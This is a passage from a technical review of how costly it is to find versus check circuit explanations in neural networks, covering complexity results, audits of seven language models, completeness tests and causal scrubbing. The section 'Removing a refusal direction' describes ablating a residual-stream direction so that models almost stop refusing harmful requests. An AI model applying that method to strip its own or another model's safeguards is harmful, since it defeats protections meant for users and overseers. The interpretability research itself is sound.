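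Adolfi and colleagues think the difference between local and global claims partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified model matches the original on the test data but not elsewhere. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of such a gap for a system's inputs instead of its neurons. A digit classifier read images as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 distinct held-out images, but it took 15 to do so on all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion. For each of the four extra blocks, there was a pair of images that differed in what the 11-block version left out and received different predictions.

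The general results in that work also resemble those for circuits. When a compact program computes the system's decisions, checking that one input can safely be dropped is coNP-complete. Choosing a sufficient set of inputs within a budget is Σ₂-complete if some combinations of input values never occur. The two kinds of explanation are quite different, but both are hard to check because each makes a claim about every case.

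### Circuits that are easy to find

Adolfi and colleagues also looked for weaker properties that a fast search can guarantee. A circuit is minimal if no smaller circuit inside it gives the same output, so removing any one neuron changes the output. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one neuron known to have this effect. Formally, it is a circuit C and a neuron v in C such that C(x) = M(x), but C without v gives a different output.

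Finding one takes polynomial time. The method puts the neurons in any order and considers removing them one after another. The network gives the right output before any neurons are removed and the wrong output once all of them are. The method tests the halfway point, then continues in the later half if the output is still right and in the earlier half if it is wrong. Each test halves the stretch that remains, so a network of 1,000 neurons needs about ten tests. The search ends at two neighbouring points, one where the output is right and one where it is wrong, and the neuron between them is the breaking point. The output may break, recover and break again along the way, but the method still works because a change from right to wrong must lie somewhere between the two ends.

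Checking the result means running the full network, the circuit, and the circuit without v once each. Discovery and checking both take little computation here, but only because the claim is so weak. The circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons, and even the whole network qualifies if removing some neuron changes its output.

The automated search from 2023 that removes one component at a time also runs in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding minimal circuits but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This may explain why such searches return interesting circuits that later turn out to contain unnecessary parts. It also means that a circuit found quickly this way may take far longer to check than to find, if someone claims that it is minimal or that it works on every input.

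How hard it is to check a claim about minimality depends on exactly what is claimed. Deciding whether a small minimal circuit exists for one input is NP-complete, but any small circuit that works proves that one does, because it contains a minimal circuit. Showing that a particular circuit is minimal requires ruling out every smaller circuit within it, and a set of 26 parts, the size of the IOI circuit, has about 67 million subsets. The minimality test devised by Shi and colleagues removes one connection at a time, so it tests a weaker property.

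### When every subset counts

Robustness is the property closest to the claim that nothing outside a circuit matters. Adolfi and colleagues define the problem for a network M, an input x, a set H of suspect neurons and a number k. The answer is yes if removing k or fewer neurons from H never changes M's output on x.

A small example network has one input neuron, four hidden neurons (E, A, B and N) and one output neuron. When the input is 1, each hidden neuron has an activation of 1 unless someone removes it. The output neuron calculates E + 2A + 2B − N from these activations, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. With all four hidden neurons present, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the network outputs 1.

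Suppose somebody proposes that E alone is the circuit. Removing A, B and N leaves a total of 1, and the output is still 1, so a single run of the circuit shows that E is sufficient on this input. The hypothesis may also claim that the other three neurons don't matter, meaning that removing any of the seven possible combinations of them never changes the output.

| Neurons removed | Total | Output |
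|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| N | 5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and N | 3 | 1 |
| B and N | 3 | 1 |
| A, B and N | 1 | 1 |

The claim is false, but only the run that removes both A and B, one of seven, shows this. Removing A or B alone has no effect on the output, because each can stand in for the other. Removing A, B and N together has no effect either, because losing N, which suppresses the output, offsets losing A and B. That same run showed E to be sufficient, so a circuit can pass the sufficiency test when the other neurons' effects cancel out.

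In a network this simple, a researcher could read the weights and skip most of the runs. With a single hidden layer, each neuron adds a fixed amount to the total, so the most damaging k neurons to remove are those that contribute most to the current output. This shortcut fails in deeper networks because a neuron's effect can depend on which others are still present. With as few as three hidden layers, the robustness problem is coNP-complete.

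The corresponding discovery problem is to find a set of at most k neurons whose removal changes the output, and Adolfi and colleagues proved it NP-complete. If the suspects include every neuron in the network, the yes-or-no version of this problem is the robustness problem with the answers swapped. A method that decides whether such a set exists therefore also decides, in the same time, whether the output is robust, and vice versa. This is the clearest support for the view that checking can take as much computation as discovery.

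A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that overlaps every circuit sufficient for the behaviour. Removing it disables all of those circuits, including any backups. Finding a small necessary circuit is at least as hard as any problem in NP. To check a proposed one, a researcher has to show that no sufficient circuit lies entirely outside it. Counting the circuits that suffice on even one input is also at least as hard as any problem in NP, which suggests that it would be hard to show there is only one.

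The table compares finding with checking for these local and global claims. "Proved" marks results from Adolfi and colleagues, and "follows" marks consequences of the definitions or of the construction above.

| Claim | Finding an example | Checking a named example |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons suffice on one input | NP-complete (proved) | Polynomial time (follows) |
| At most u neurons suffice on every input | Σ₂-complete (proved) | coNP-complete (follows) |
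| A circuit of at most u neurons is minimal on one input | NP-complete (proved) | In coNP (follows) |
| A circuit is quasi-minimal on one input | Polynomial time (proved) | Polynomial time (follows) |
| Removing at most k neurons changes the output on one input | NP-complete (proved) | Polynomial time (follows) |
| No removal of at most k suspects changes the output on one input | Nothing to find | coNP-complete (proved) |
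| A set of at most k neurons overlaps every circuit sufficient on one input | NP-hard, in Σ₂ (proved) | In coNP (follows) |

### A short list of suspects

The cost of the robustness question can be confined to the size of the suspect set. The method is simply to try every subset of H with at most k members. There are at most 2^|H| of these, where |H| is the number of suspects, and each takes one run. Total time is therefore at most

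f(|H|) × nᶜ

where f may grow explosively, n is the size of the network and c is a constant. Problems with a bound of this form are fixed-parameter tractable. Ten suspects have 1,023 non-empty subsets, whether the network has a thousand neurons or a billion, although each run of the larger network takes more computing.

Few other restrictions help. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem probably has no method of this kind when only the network's depth, its weights and biases, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and k are small. Limiting k makes exhaustive checking possible, since there are roughly nᵏ sets to try, but the exponent grows with k. For the 118 attention heads outside the IOI circuit, testing every set of one or two heads takes 7,021 ablated runs per prompt. Including sets of three raises the total to 273,937, and testing every possible set would take about 3 × 10³⁵ runs.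 Researchers have directly measured how much work it takes to check some such claims in audits of seven language models.

A researcher can therefore settle a claim about ten named backup heads on a given prompt, whatever the size of the model. But she has to choose the ten, and the result doesn't cover any backup head she left out. Choosing which heads to test is a form of discovery, so it adds back some of the work saved in checking.

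Checking robustness across every input is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the check remains tractable if both the number of input neurons and the number of neurons being tested are small. This doesn't help much with language models, because they accept far too many different texts.

### Whether trained networks are kinder

All the hardness results are about the worst case. Under standard assumptions, they rule out a method that is always correct and always fast, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The network built from acquaintances is hard to explain because its designer encoded a hard problem in it, and training might produce a much more orderly network.

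A huge number of possible circuits doesn't prove that a problem is hard, either. Adolfi and colleagues warn against this inference themselves, using the example of finding the shortest network of direct links that connects a set of points. The number of candidate networks is exponential, but a simple method finds the best one quickly. Quasi-minimal circuits can also be found quickly despite the huge number of candidates.

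The results are also limited in scope. They treat individual neurons in multi-layer perceptrons as components and mostly require outputs to match exactly, while much circuit research studies attention heads and uses average scores. Adolfi and colleagues reply that the results are relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons. That is reasonable for neurons, but it leaves open how hard the problem is for 144 heads. Researchers who accept an average over a stated set of prompts also avoid the global problem.

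They defend studying the worst case by arguing that so little is known about the structure of trained networks that it makes sense to ask first which problems can be solved without any assumptions. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. They also suggest that the worst case gives a lower bound on real-world difficulty, which is surprising because a worst case normally gives an upper one. Their evidence is that existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts, as Shi and colleagues found. This fits their theory, but poor search methods or badly chosen tests could produce the same failures, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

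Redundancy in a network could reduce the work of discovering a circuit while increasing the work of checking it. If many circuits can do the same job, a search is more likely to find one of them. But each is then a competing explanation, so it is harder to show that the circuit found is the one that matters.

Even a claim about every possible input can be checked when the system's structure is known. Simas could check a digit classifier on all 4.3 billion possible images without running it on each one, because the classifier was a decision tree, which sorts images through a series of simple tests. All images that reach the same end point of the tree get the same prediction, so comparing the end points settled the question for every image. A trained neural network doesn't come with such a grouping of inputs. Somebody would first have to find one and show that it is accurate, which Simas counts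 as additional work.

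## What each kind of claim cost in audits of seven language models

He et al. measured how much work it takes to check claims about seven ordinary instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, whereas hardness results describe the worst possible network. They tested claims that some small set of attention heads suffices for a task, and claims that no smaller set does. They also counted the interventions they had used to find those sets, so their work is probably the most direct comparison of checking with discovery.

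### Exchanging heads between two prompts

Their test is an interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as running the network on one input while setting some of its internal variables to the values they would have had on another. He and colleagues call the first input the base and the second the donor.

For the IOI task, the base prompt repeats "John" and the donor prompt repeats "Mary". The researchers copy the chosen heads' outputs at the last token from the donor run into the base run. The trial succeeds if the model then assigns "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

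A set's success rate is the share of random prompt pairs on which this works. The set suffices at a threshold of 0.9 if its success rate is above 0.9. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that suffices.

In GPT-2 small, the best single head succeeds on 7% of pairs, the best two heads on 47%, and the best three on 90.5%. All three are S-inhibition heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. When their outputs are replaced with the donor's, they steer the name movers away from "Mary" instead of "John". The name movers then copy "John", even though their own outputs were not replaced. A set of heads can therefore suffice on this test even if none of them copies the answer.

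### The least a claim can cost

He and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of trials. Suppose a researcher accepts a probability of at most a of asserting a false claim, and her test is certain to assert the true one eventually. On average, she needs at least

log(1/a) / D*

trials. D* is the average amount of evidence that one trial provides against the most similar network for which the claim is false, if she divides her trials among the possible experiments in the best way. When a very similar network would falsify the claim, the two give nearly the same results, so each trial is worth little. When a network that falsifies the claim gives exactly the same results, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough.

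For the claim that a set suffices, the closest falsifying case is a success rate exactly at the threshold. If the true rate is m and the threshold is t,

D* = m log(m/t) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − t))

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one set of at most five heads succeeded on 94% of IOI pairs. With a threshold of 0.9, D* is about 0.0102. At a 5% chance of error, the bound is log(1/0.05)/D*, or about 293 trials. The audit took 532 trials.

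The test resembles the betting method that Asiaee used, with a score in place of the gambler's money. In a simplified version for a threshold of 0.9, each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90 (about 1.056), and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10 (0.5). At a true rate of exactly 0.9, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. The score starts at 1, and the researchers certify the claim once it reaches 20. The full version combines several such bets and averages them over several candidate sets.

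### From search to live test

The audits covered three tasks: completing sentences such as "The capital of France is", answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and IOI. Not every model was tested on every task, so there were 16 combinations of model and task. Most of them used the following procedure.

1. **Search.** On 256 prompt pairs, the researchers exchanged every head in the model on its own and kept the 32 with the largest effect. They then built larger sets from these, adding one head at a time and keeping the six best sets at each size.
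2. **Pilot.** They measured the three best sets of each size on 4,000 new pairs.
3. **Registration.** They wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" for seven thresholds from 0.5 to 0.98. Each claim came with up to six candidate sets and a predicted cost, which they obtained by simulating the test 400 times.
4. **Live test.** They drew a new prompt pair for every trial and continued until the score reached 20 or the budget ran out.
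5. **Validation.** They measured each certified set again on 5,000 to 20,000 more pairs.

The live test doesn't require the search to be good. It counts evidence for a set only after the search has proposed that set, and it gives more weight to sets near the top of the list, with 1/2 for the first candidate, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. For some claims, the model had as many as 10²⁶ possible sets of the permitted size. Weighting all possible sets equally would have multiplied the number of trials by a median of 3.4. The increase is this small because evidence accumulates by multiplication, so the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

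The researchers registered 224 claims and tested 223, leaving out one that was predicted to exceed the budget. They certified 220, using between 32 and 45,329 trials for each and about 1,500 on average. That average is broadly in line with the 102 to 1,545 runs that Asiaee needed for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Every certified set also cleared its threshold in validation.

For 89% of the certified claims, the cost fell within the range that He and colleagues had predicted would contain 80% of results. A checker could therefore estimate the cost of such a test in advance, although the predictions depended on a fairly large pilot.

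The near-perfect record is weak evidence of how often circuit hypotheses are true, because He and colleagues registered a claim only if a set had already beaten the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points in the pilot. They were measuring how much work it takes to confirm claims that were probably true.

### One witness against every smaller set

A single set of three heads can establish the existential claim that at most three heads suffice. He and colleagues call such a set a witness. Once there is enough evidence for one witness, the success rates of the other sets are irrelevant.

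The claim that no set of two heads suffices needs evidence about every pair. A trial on one pair gives no evidence about the others, so the lower bound on trials for the whole claim is the sum of the lower bounds for the individual pairs.

The table gives the number of trials at a threshold of 0.9 for some of the 16 combinations. The fourth column is for the smallest set size the researchers registered.

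| Model and task | Heads | Certified circuit size | Trials to show that some set suffices | Trials to rule out every single head | Trials to rule out every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, capitals | 336 | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, capitals | 336 | 2 | 132 | 800 | A pair suffices |
| Qwen2.5 3B, capitals | 576 | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | 576 | 3 or 4 | 11,794 | 1,152 | 331,200 |
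| SmolLM2 360M, capitals | 480 | 3 to 5 | 14,093 | 960 | 230,944 |
| Granite 3.1 2B, IOI | 1,280 | 2 to 4 | 1,944 | 2,560 | Not attempted |

Ruling out a pair can take only two trials. Qwen2.5 3B has 165,600 pairs of heads, so 331,200 trials is exactly two per pair. If a pair's success rate were 0.9, it would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to rule it out. Pairs that came closer to the threshold received more trials, in some cases hundreds.

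The universal claim also needs no correction for the number of sets. The researchers can assert it wrongly only if they dismiss a set that suffices, and the chance of dismissing any particular sufficient set is at most 5%, whether they test ten other sets or a hundred thousand. The work therefore comes entirely from the number of sets they have to test.

The researchers certified all 118 universal claims they tested, using 2.29 million trials in total. The ten claims about pairs took about 2.02 million of these. With both kinds of claim certified, the researchers knew the exact circuit size at this threshold in six of the 16 combinations. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but exactly three in the smaller and larger Qwen models, though all three models answer almost perfectly. A circuit size established for one model therefore can't be assumed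 to hold for a closely related model.

Exhaustive testing would soon become infeasible for larger sets. For IOI in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the circuit size is either three or four. Ruling out three would mean testing about 6.3 million triples with two trials each, or about 12.5 million trials. He and colleagues didn't test pairs in models with more than 200,000 of them, such as Granite, which has 818,560. Their claims remained feasible to check because the sets were so small, whereas the coNP-completeness result for robustness concerns removals of any size.

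### Discovery and checking on the same scale

The search used 6.5 million interventions and the pilot another 1.5 million. The 220 successful certificates used about 335,000. Finding the sets therefore took about 24 times as many interventions as confirming that they suffice.

That ratio leaves out the three claims that failed. All three were about SmolLM2 360M at a threshold of 0.98, where the most-tested sets had success rates between 0.9804 and 0.9810. Each used up its budget of 200,000 trials, so together they took nearly twice as many trials as the 220 successful claims. Including them lowers the ratio to about nine to one.

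Whether the pilot belongs with discovery is also debatable. It measured sets that the search had already found, which is a kind of checking, but the researchers used it to decide which claims to register. If it counts as checking, the ratio falls below three to one.

Checking a claim about all pairs took about as many interventions as the average search, within a factor of four. The search averaged about 406,000 interventions for each of the 16 combinations, while the successful certificates took about 21,000. Ruling out every pair took between 113,000 and 331,000 in the ten combinations where the researchers tried it, with an average of 202,000. For Granite, two trials per pair would take 1.6 million, or four times the average search.

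These averages combine models of different sizes. The first step of the search exchanges every head on 256 prompt pairs, which takes 86,000 interventions in a model with 336 heads and 328,000 in Granite. He et al. report only the total for the search, so the comparison for any single model is approximate.

More seriously, interventions did not all take the same amount of computing. During the search, the researchers tried many sets on the same prompts, so they stored the activations for the earlier tokens and recomputed only the last one. The tests that ruled out single heads and pairs used the same shortcut, so they can be fairly compared with the search. But each live trial of a sufficient set used a new prompt pair and needed two full forward passes.

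The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so the two full passes in a live trial process 28 tokens, while a search intervention processes one. If every prompt were that long, the 335,000 live trials would process about 9.4 million tokens, slightly more than the 8 million for the search and pilot interventions. This estimate is rough because it ignores the runs needed to fill the store and the fact that computers process a prompt's tokens in parallel. But much of the apparent reduction in work may come from counting interventions instead of measuring computation.

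### Claims close to the threshold

The number of trials needed to certify a set depends on the gap g between its success rate and the threshold. When g is small, D* is approximately g² / (2t(1 − t)), so halving the gap quadruples the number of trials, as halving the margin does in Hoeffding's formula.

At a threshold of 0.9, the lower bound is about 5,400 trials for a gap of one percentage point and 21,600 for half a point. He and colleagues also tested this on GPT-2 small, where they had measured the success rate of every set of up to 14 influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs, so they could simulate audits hundreds of times knowing the true answer. The table shows the results for the claim that some set of at most three heads suffices. The best such set has a success rate of 0.9053.

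| Threshold | Gap in percentage points | Lower bound on trials | Median trials used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8653 | 4 | 397 | 4,458 |
| 0.8853 | 2 | 1,441 | 11,080 |
| 0.8953 | 1 | 5,456 | 31,983 |
| 0.9003 | 0.5 | 21,194 | 98,648 |
| 0.9028 | 0.25 | 83,496 | 399,209 |

The audits used 5 to 11 times the minimum, partly because they involved finding the best of 470 candidate sets. In a small recurrent network, the same inverse-square pattern held up to about 25 billion simulated trials.

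A researcher who is free to choose the claim can avoid most of these trials. Checking a claim of 0.8653 instead of 0.9028 for the same three heads takes about one-ninetieth as many. But somebody checking another person's claim has to accept the stated threshold, which may lie just below the true rate. The number of trials needed can therefore differ greatly between two models that differ only in their training seed. With a threshold of 0.9, checking the claim that two heads suffice took a median of 528 trials in one retrained copy of GPT-2 small and 72,728 in another.

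Many researchers skip such tests and only check whether measured success on one batch of prompts is above the threshold. He and colleagues simulated this practice for claims that were false by half a percentage point. Researchers following it would have accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time even with 2,000. Their own test made no such errors in 3,600 simulated audits of false claims.

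Random error is part of the problem. For a success rate of 0.9, the standard error is 3 percentage points on 100 prompts and 0.7 on 2,000, so a shortfall of half a point is easy to miss. The batch method makes this worse by selecting the best result from 106 or 470 candidate sets. A faithfulness score measured on a few hundred prompts is still useful when it is far above the threshold, but it is inconclusive when it is close.

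### Removing a refusal direction

He and colleagues applied the same procedure to a safety behaviour. Instruction-tuned models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier research had traced this refusal to a single direction in the residual stream, a pattern across the stream's list of numbers. Removing the direction means subtracting that pattern at every layer and position.

The researchers tested the claim that removing some direction makes a model refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. The candidate directions were differences between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Before any direction was removed, five of the seven models refused between 65% and 91% of the harmful requests. For each of these five, the researchers certified the claim in 120 to 200 live trials. With the certified direction removed, none of the five refused more than 1.4% of 572 harmful requests.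 The researchers also certified the reverse claim, that adding some direction makes a model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, in 120 to 886 trials.

Finding the directions took 2,760 to 4,680 generated responses for each audit, plus 1,200 for the pilot. Checking the claim at the 90% threshold took less than a tenth as much work as finding the direction. The storage shortcut does not distort this comparison, because the search and the live test both consisted of generated responses.

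However, the certified claim doesn't show that removing the direction reduced refusals. SmolLM2 360M refuses only 6% of harmful requests without any intervention, so the claim that it answers more than 90% of them once a direction is removed would have passed even if the direction had no effect. The claim was certified in 120 trials, but He and colleagues left this model out of their main results for that reason. They also counted a response as a refusal only if one of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 12 tokens, so a refusal worded differently would have counted as an answer.

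He and colleagues describe their result using a stronger reading, that refusals depend on one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The categories had clearly different directions. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories. A direction computed from all 11 categories together suppressed refusals broadly.

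The two results are compatible, because He and colleagues tested only harmful requests and claimed only that some direction works. But if several directions work, finding one of them doesn't identify the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues, using refusal as an example, warn that an ablation that changes refusals doesn't establish that the researcher has found "the" refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new ways of tricking the model. The 200 trials therefore answered a narrower question than the one people usually ask about refusal.

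### Limits of a final-token test

He and colleagues exchanged heads only at the last token of the prompt. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads and the three kinds of name mover act at that token. The other nine of the 26 heads act earlier in the sentence, so no exchange at the last token can reveal them.

The universal claims would take much more work to check if they included the earlier positions. In a 14-token sentence, GPT-2 small has 2,016 combinations of head and position, so the number of pairs to rule out would rise from 10,296 to about 2 million.

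The audits also tested only whether a set of components suffices for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why a sufficient set can be much smaller than the whole circuit. In their example, an imaginary network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to produce the answer. Restoring the neuron alone restores the behaviour, because its activation already contains the head's contribution. They call such a set a cross-section of the circuit. The three S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are a similar cross-section, and proving that no smaller one exists would not show what the rest of the circuit contains.

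The certificates also cover only an average over randomly generated prompts, not every possible prompt. Claims about every input are harder to check, even when they concern a few input features instead of a circuit. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) reports that checking whether those features fix a multi-layer perceptron's answer, whatever the other features are, is coNP-complete.

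The tasks were also simple. Each had a one-token answer, and a model counted as correct if it gave that answer a higher probability than one alternative. By this measure, SmolLM2 1.7B got 98.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, but the correct letter was its most likely next token only 7% of the time. A set of heads that changes which of two letters the model finds more likely may explain very little about what the model would write.

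## Claims that a circuit is complete or that no other pathway exists

He and colleagues could rule out every pair of heads because they claimed only that no pair was enough to change the answer. Calling a circuit complete is a broader claim, covering everything the rest of the network might contribute, including what it might contribute if part of the circuit failed. Researchers use two definitions of completeness. Checking the IOI circuit takes a single ablation experiment under the looser definition and about 67 million under the strict one.

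### The strict definition

Wang and colleagues wrote the strict definition to deal with networks that contain duplicate circuits. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F be the average logit difference that the remaining components produce after an ablation. For any subset K of the circuit, F(C \ K) is the score of the circuit without K, and F(M \ K) is the score of the full model without K. The incompleteness score of K is

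|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

The circuit is complete if this score is small for every K. A complete circuit must therefore match the model when both are intact and when the same parts are removed from both.

If a researcher has found only one of two identical circuits, she can let K be that whole circuit. Her circuit then fails, but the model still succeeds because it can use the other one. The large difference between them shows that her circuit is incomplete.

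A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ (67,108,864) subsets. Each subset needs two averages, so at 500 prompts per average a full check would take about 67 billion runs. Wang and colleagues instead tested a small number of subsets, which they chose in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random. They removed each class of head in turn, such as all the name movers. They also ran a greedy search that started with an empty subset. At each step, the search drew ten heads at random from the circuit and added the one that raised the incompleteness score most.

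The random subsets and the classes all had small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09. At that score, with the same heads removed from both, the circuit and the model differed by 87% of the full model's logit difference. One such subset consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not explain why these mixtures mattered.

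Ten random subsets are weak evidence. If none of them fails, a researcher can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of all subsets fail, so up to 17 million still could. The greedy search was far more efficient. The largest subset that Wang and colleagues list has seven heads and takes about 70 trials to build, so ten such searches take about 700. A few hundred trials were therefore enough to refute completeness, while confirming it would have taken all 67 million. A greedy search that found nothing would not have confirmed it either, because it can miss combinations of heads that seem harmless individually.

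The less demanding tests were still somewhat useful, because they showed that the simpler 13-head circuit was incomplete despite its high faithfulness. The greedy search gave both circuits similarly bad scores.

A circuit could pass for every K and still leave out two components whose effects always cancel, even though removing either one alone would change the output. The strict definition only involves removing parts of the circuit from the model, so it would not detect these outside components.

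### One experiment instead of 67 million

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a much cheaper definition, which they took from an earlier benchmark. They ablate the whole circuit once and measure how much of the behaviour is left:

completeness = (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here F(∅) is the score with every component ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it does as much damage as removing everything. A score of 1 means the model works just as well without the circuit.

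They applied this to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked neurons in the MLP layers by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, took the top-ranked neurons as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. With about 200 neurons, the circuit scored close to perfect on both faithfulness and completeness.

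Such a test needs four averages: one each for the full model, the model with everything ablated, the circuit alone, and the model without the circuit. For 40 sentences, that takes 160 forward passes, plus those needed to calculate the replacement activations. The strict definition requires checking every subset of the circuit, and a circuit of 200 neurons has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ subsets.

If K is empty, the incompleteness score compares the intact circuit with the intact model, which is the test of faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, the score compares the model without the circuit to a model with everything ablated, which is the test of completeness that takes less computation. A researcher who reports both tests has checked only two of the subsets in the strict definition.

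A network with three components shows what someone checking a circuit might miss. Component A works out the answer, and B1 and B2 can each copy it to the output. The network succeeds if A and at least one of B1 and B2 are working. Suppose somebody proposes that A and B1 are the circuit. In the table, 1 means success and 0 means failure.

| Removed (K) | Circuit without K | Full network without K | Incompleteness score |
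|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful (first row), and removing it destroys the behaviour (last row), so it gets a perfect score on the definition that takes less work to check. But the hypothesis leaves out a second pathway, B2. That definition's test misses B2 because removing A leaves B2 with nothing to copy. Only the third row, where B1 fails and A still works, reveals B2.

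The IOI heads appear to have this structure. When Wang and colleagues removed the four S-inhibition heads from their circuit, the logit difference fell to 0.24, even though all the name movers and backup name movers remained. Someone who had found the S-inhibition heads but none of the backups might see the behaviour vanish after removing them and conclude that their circuit was complete.

The easier test is to remove the circuit and check whether the behavior persists. It detects a second circuit that shares no parts with the first, because the second keeps working. If the behavior disappears, that is good evidence against a fully separate pathway but weak evidence against one that branches off from a component in the circuit.

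### Components that act only when others fail

B2 is a backup component, so its measured effect would be zero in a sweep that ablates one component at a time. Self-repair is the general name for the rest of a network making up for a missing part.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real example. After Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, heads that had helped only slightly became the main contributors. Both negative name movers also lowered the correct name's score by less, and one began to raise it. The loss was only 5% because several kinds of head changed, not just the backups.

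Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mostly to the subject, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues selected heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the removal, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. A lower threshold would have put more heads in the "complete" circuit.

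They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing. They did not test this, and did not know whether other behaviours had similar backups.

Self-repair can also hide the importance of components that are active all the time. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that activation patching gives a component a lower score if later components compensate for the change. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in a 2023 paper. In one of the IOI circuit tests, removing the third name mover after the other two even raised the logit difference, from 1.91 to 2.11.

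One way around this is to measure a component's direct effect, which is what it contributes to the output without passing through later components. Kramár and colleagues point out that this is easy to calculate for every component at once. But measuring direct effects misses any component that works through others, such as the S-inhibition heads, and everything that happens at earlier words in the sentence. It would also miss a dormant backup, which contributes little until another component fails.

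A backup is easier to find when the researcher already knows what it backs up. Wang and colleagues had identified the three name movers, so they removed them and repeated their search for heads that affect the output directly, which took one more sweep of the model. In principle, a researcher could keep removing whatever she finds and sweeping again until the behaviour is gone, using one sweep per layer of backups. If she didn't know what to remove first, she would have to test combinations, and ruling out all pairs already takes about as many interventions as an average search.

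### Replacing everything irrelevant at once

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a whole hypothesis in one procedure. If a hypothesis is true, many activations should be interchangeable. An activation that doesn't matter could be replaced with its value on any other input, and one that matters only because it carries a certain fact could be replaced with its value on any other input for which that fact is the same. The method makes all these replacements together and measures how well the model still performs.

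To state a hypothesis precisely, a researcher draws a graph of the model's components and a graph of the simpler calculation they are supposed to carry out. She then matches each step of the calculation to a component, and any component without a match counts as irrelevant.

Take a network that receives three numbers and has to determine whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Components A, B and C feed into D, which produces the answer. According to the hypothesis, A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C and the third number are irrelevant. One round of causal scrubbing goes like this:

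1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes.
2. Draw another input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4). Here the first number passes the check and the second fails.
3. For A, draw a new input whose first number also passes, such as (9, 1, 2). Keep the 9, but replace the other two numbers with random ones, since A should ignore them.
4. For B, draw a new input whose second number also fails, such as (2, 3, 8), and keep only the 3.
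5. For C, use the activation from any input at all.
6. Run D on this mixture and compare its answer with the right answer for the reference input.

The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results. In a deeper network, the researcher applies the same procedure backwards from each component to the ones that feed it. If the average performance falls well below the original model's, the hypothesis is wrong or leaves something out.

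The number of rounds doesn't depend on how many components are irrelevant, because each round replaces them all. But a single round takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass. Testing Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced meant combining activations from up to 51 inputs in each round.

That hypothesis had three parts. The first was about which heads carry information to the output, and the other two were about how those heads obtain it. The first part preserved 88% of the performance when combined with one of the others and 84% with the other. All three together preserved 72%, so the account was roughly right but wrong in some details. In a second experiment, on a two-layer language model, the standard explanation of induction heads preserved only 35%. The researchers then let information flow through several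 more pathways, which raised the figure to 86%. They had learned from the failed test that the hypothesis was incomplete, without searching over subsets, and repeated tests helped them improve it.

Causal scrubbing is likely to miss dormant backups. Its replacement activations come from ordinary runs on other inputs, in which the main components were working and the backups were idle, so it swaps one idle activation for another, which makes no difference. It is therefore better suited to checking how a model normally performs a task than to showing that no other pathway could take over.

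### When a false hypothesis passes

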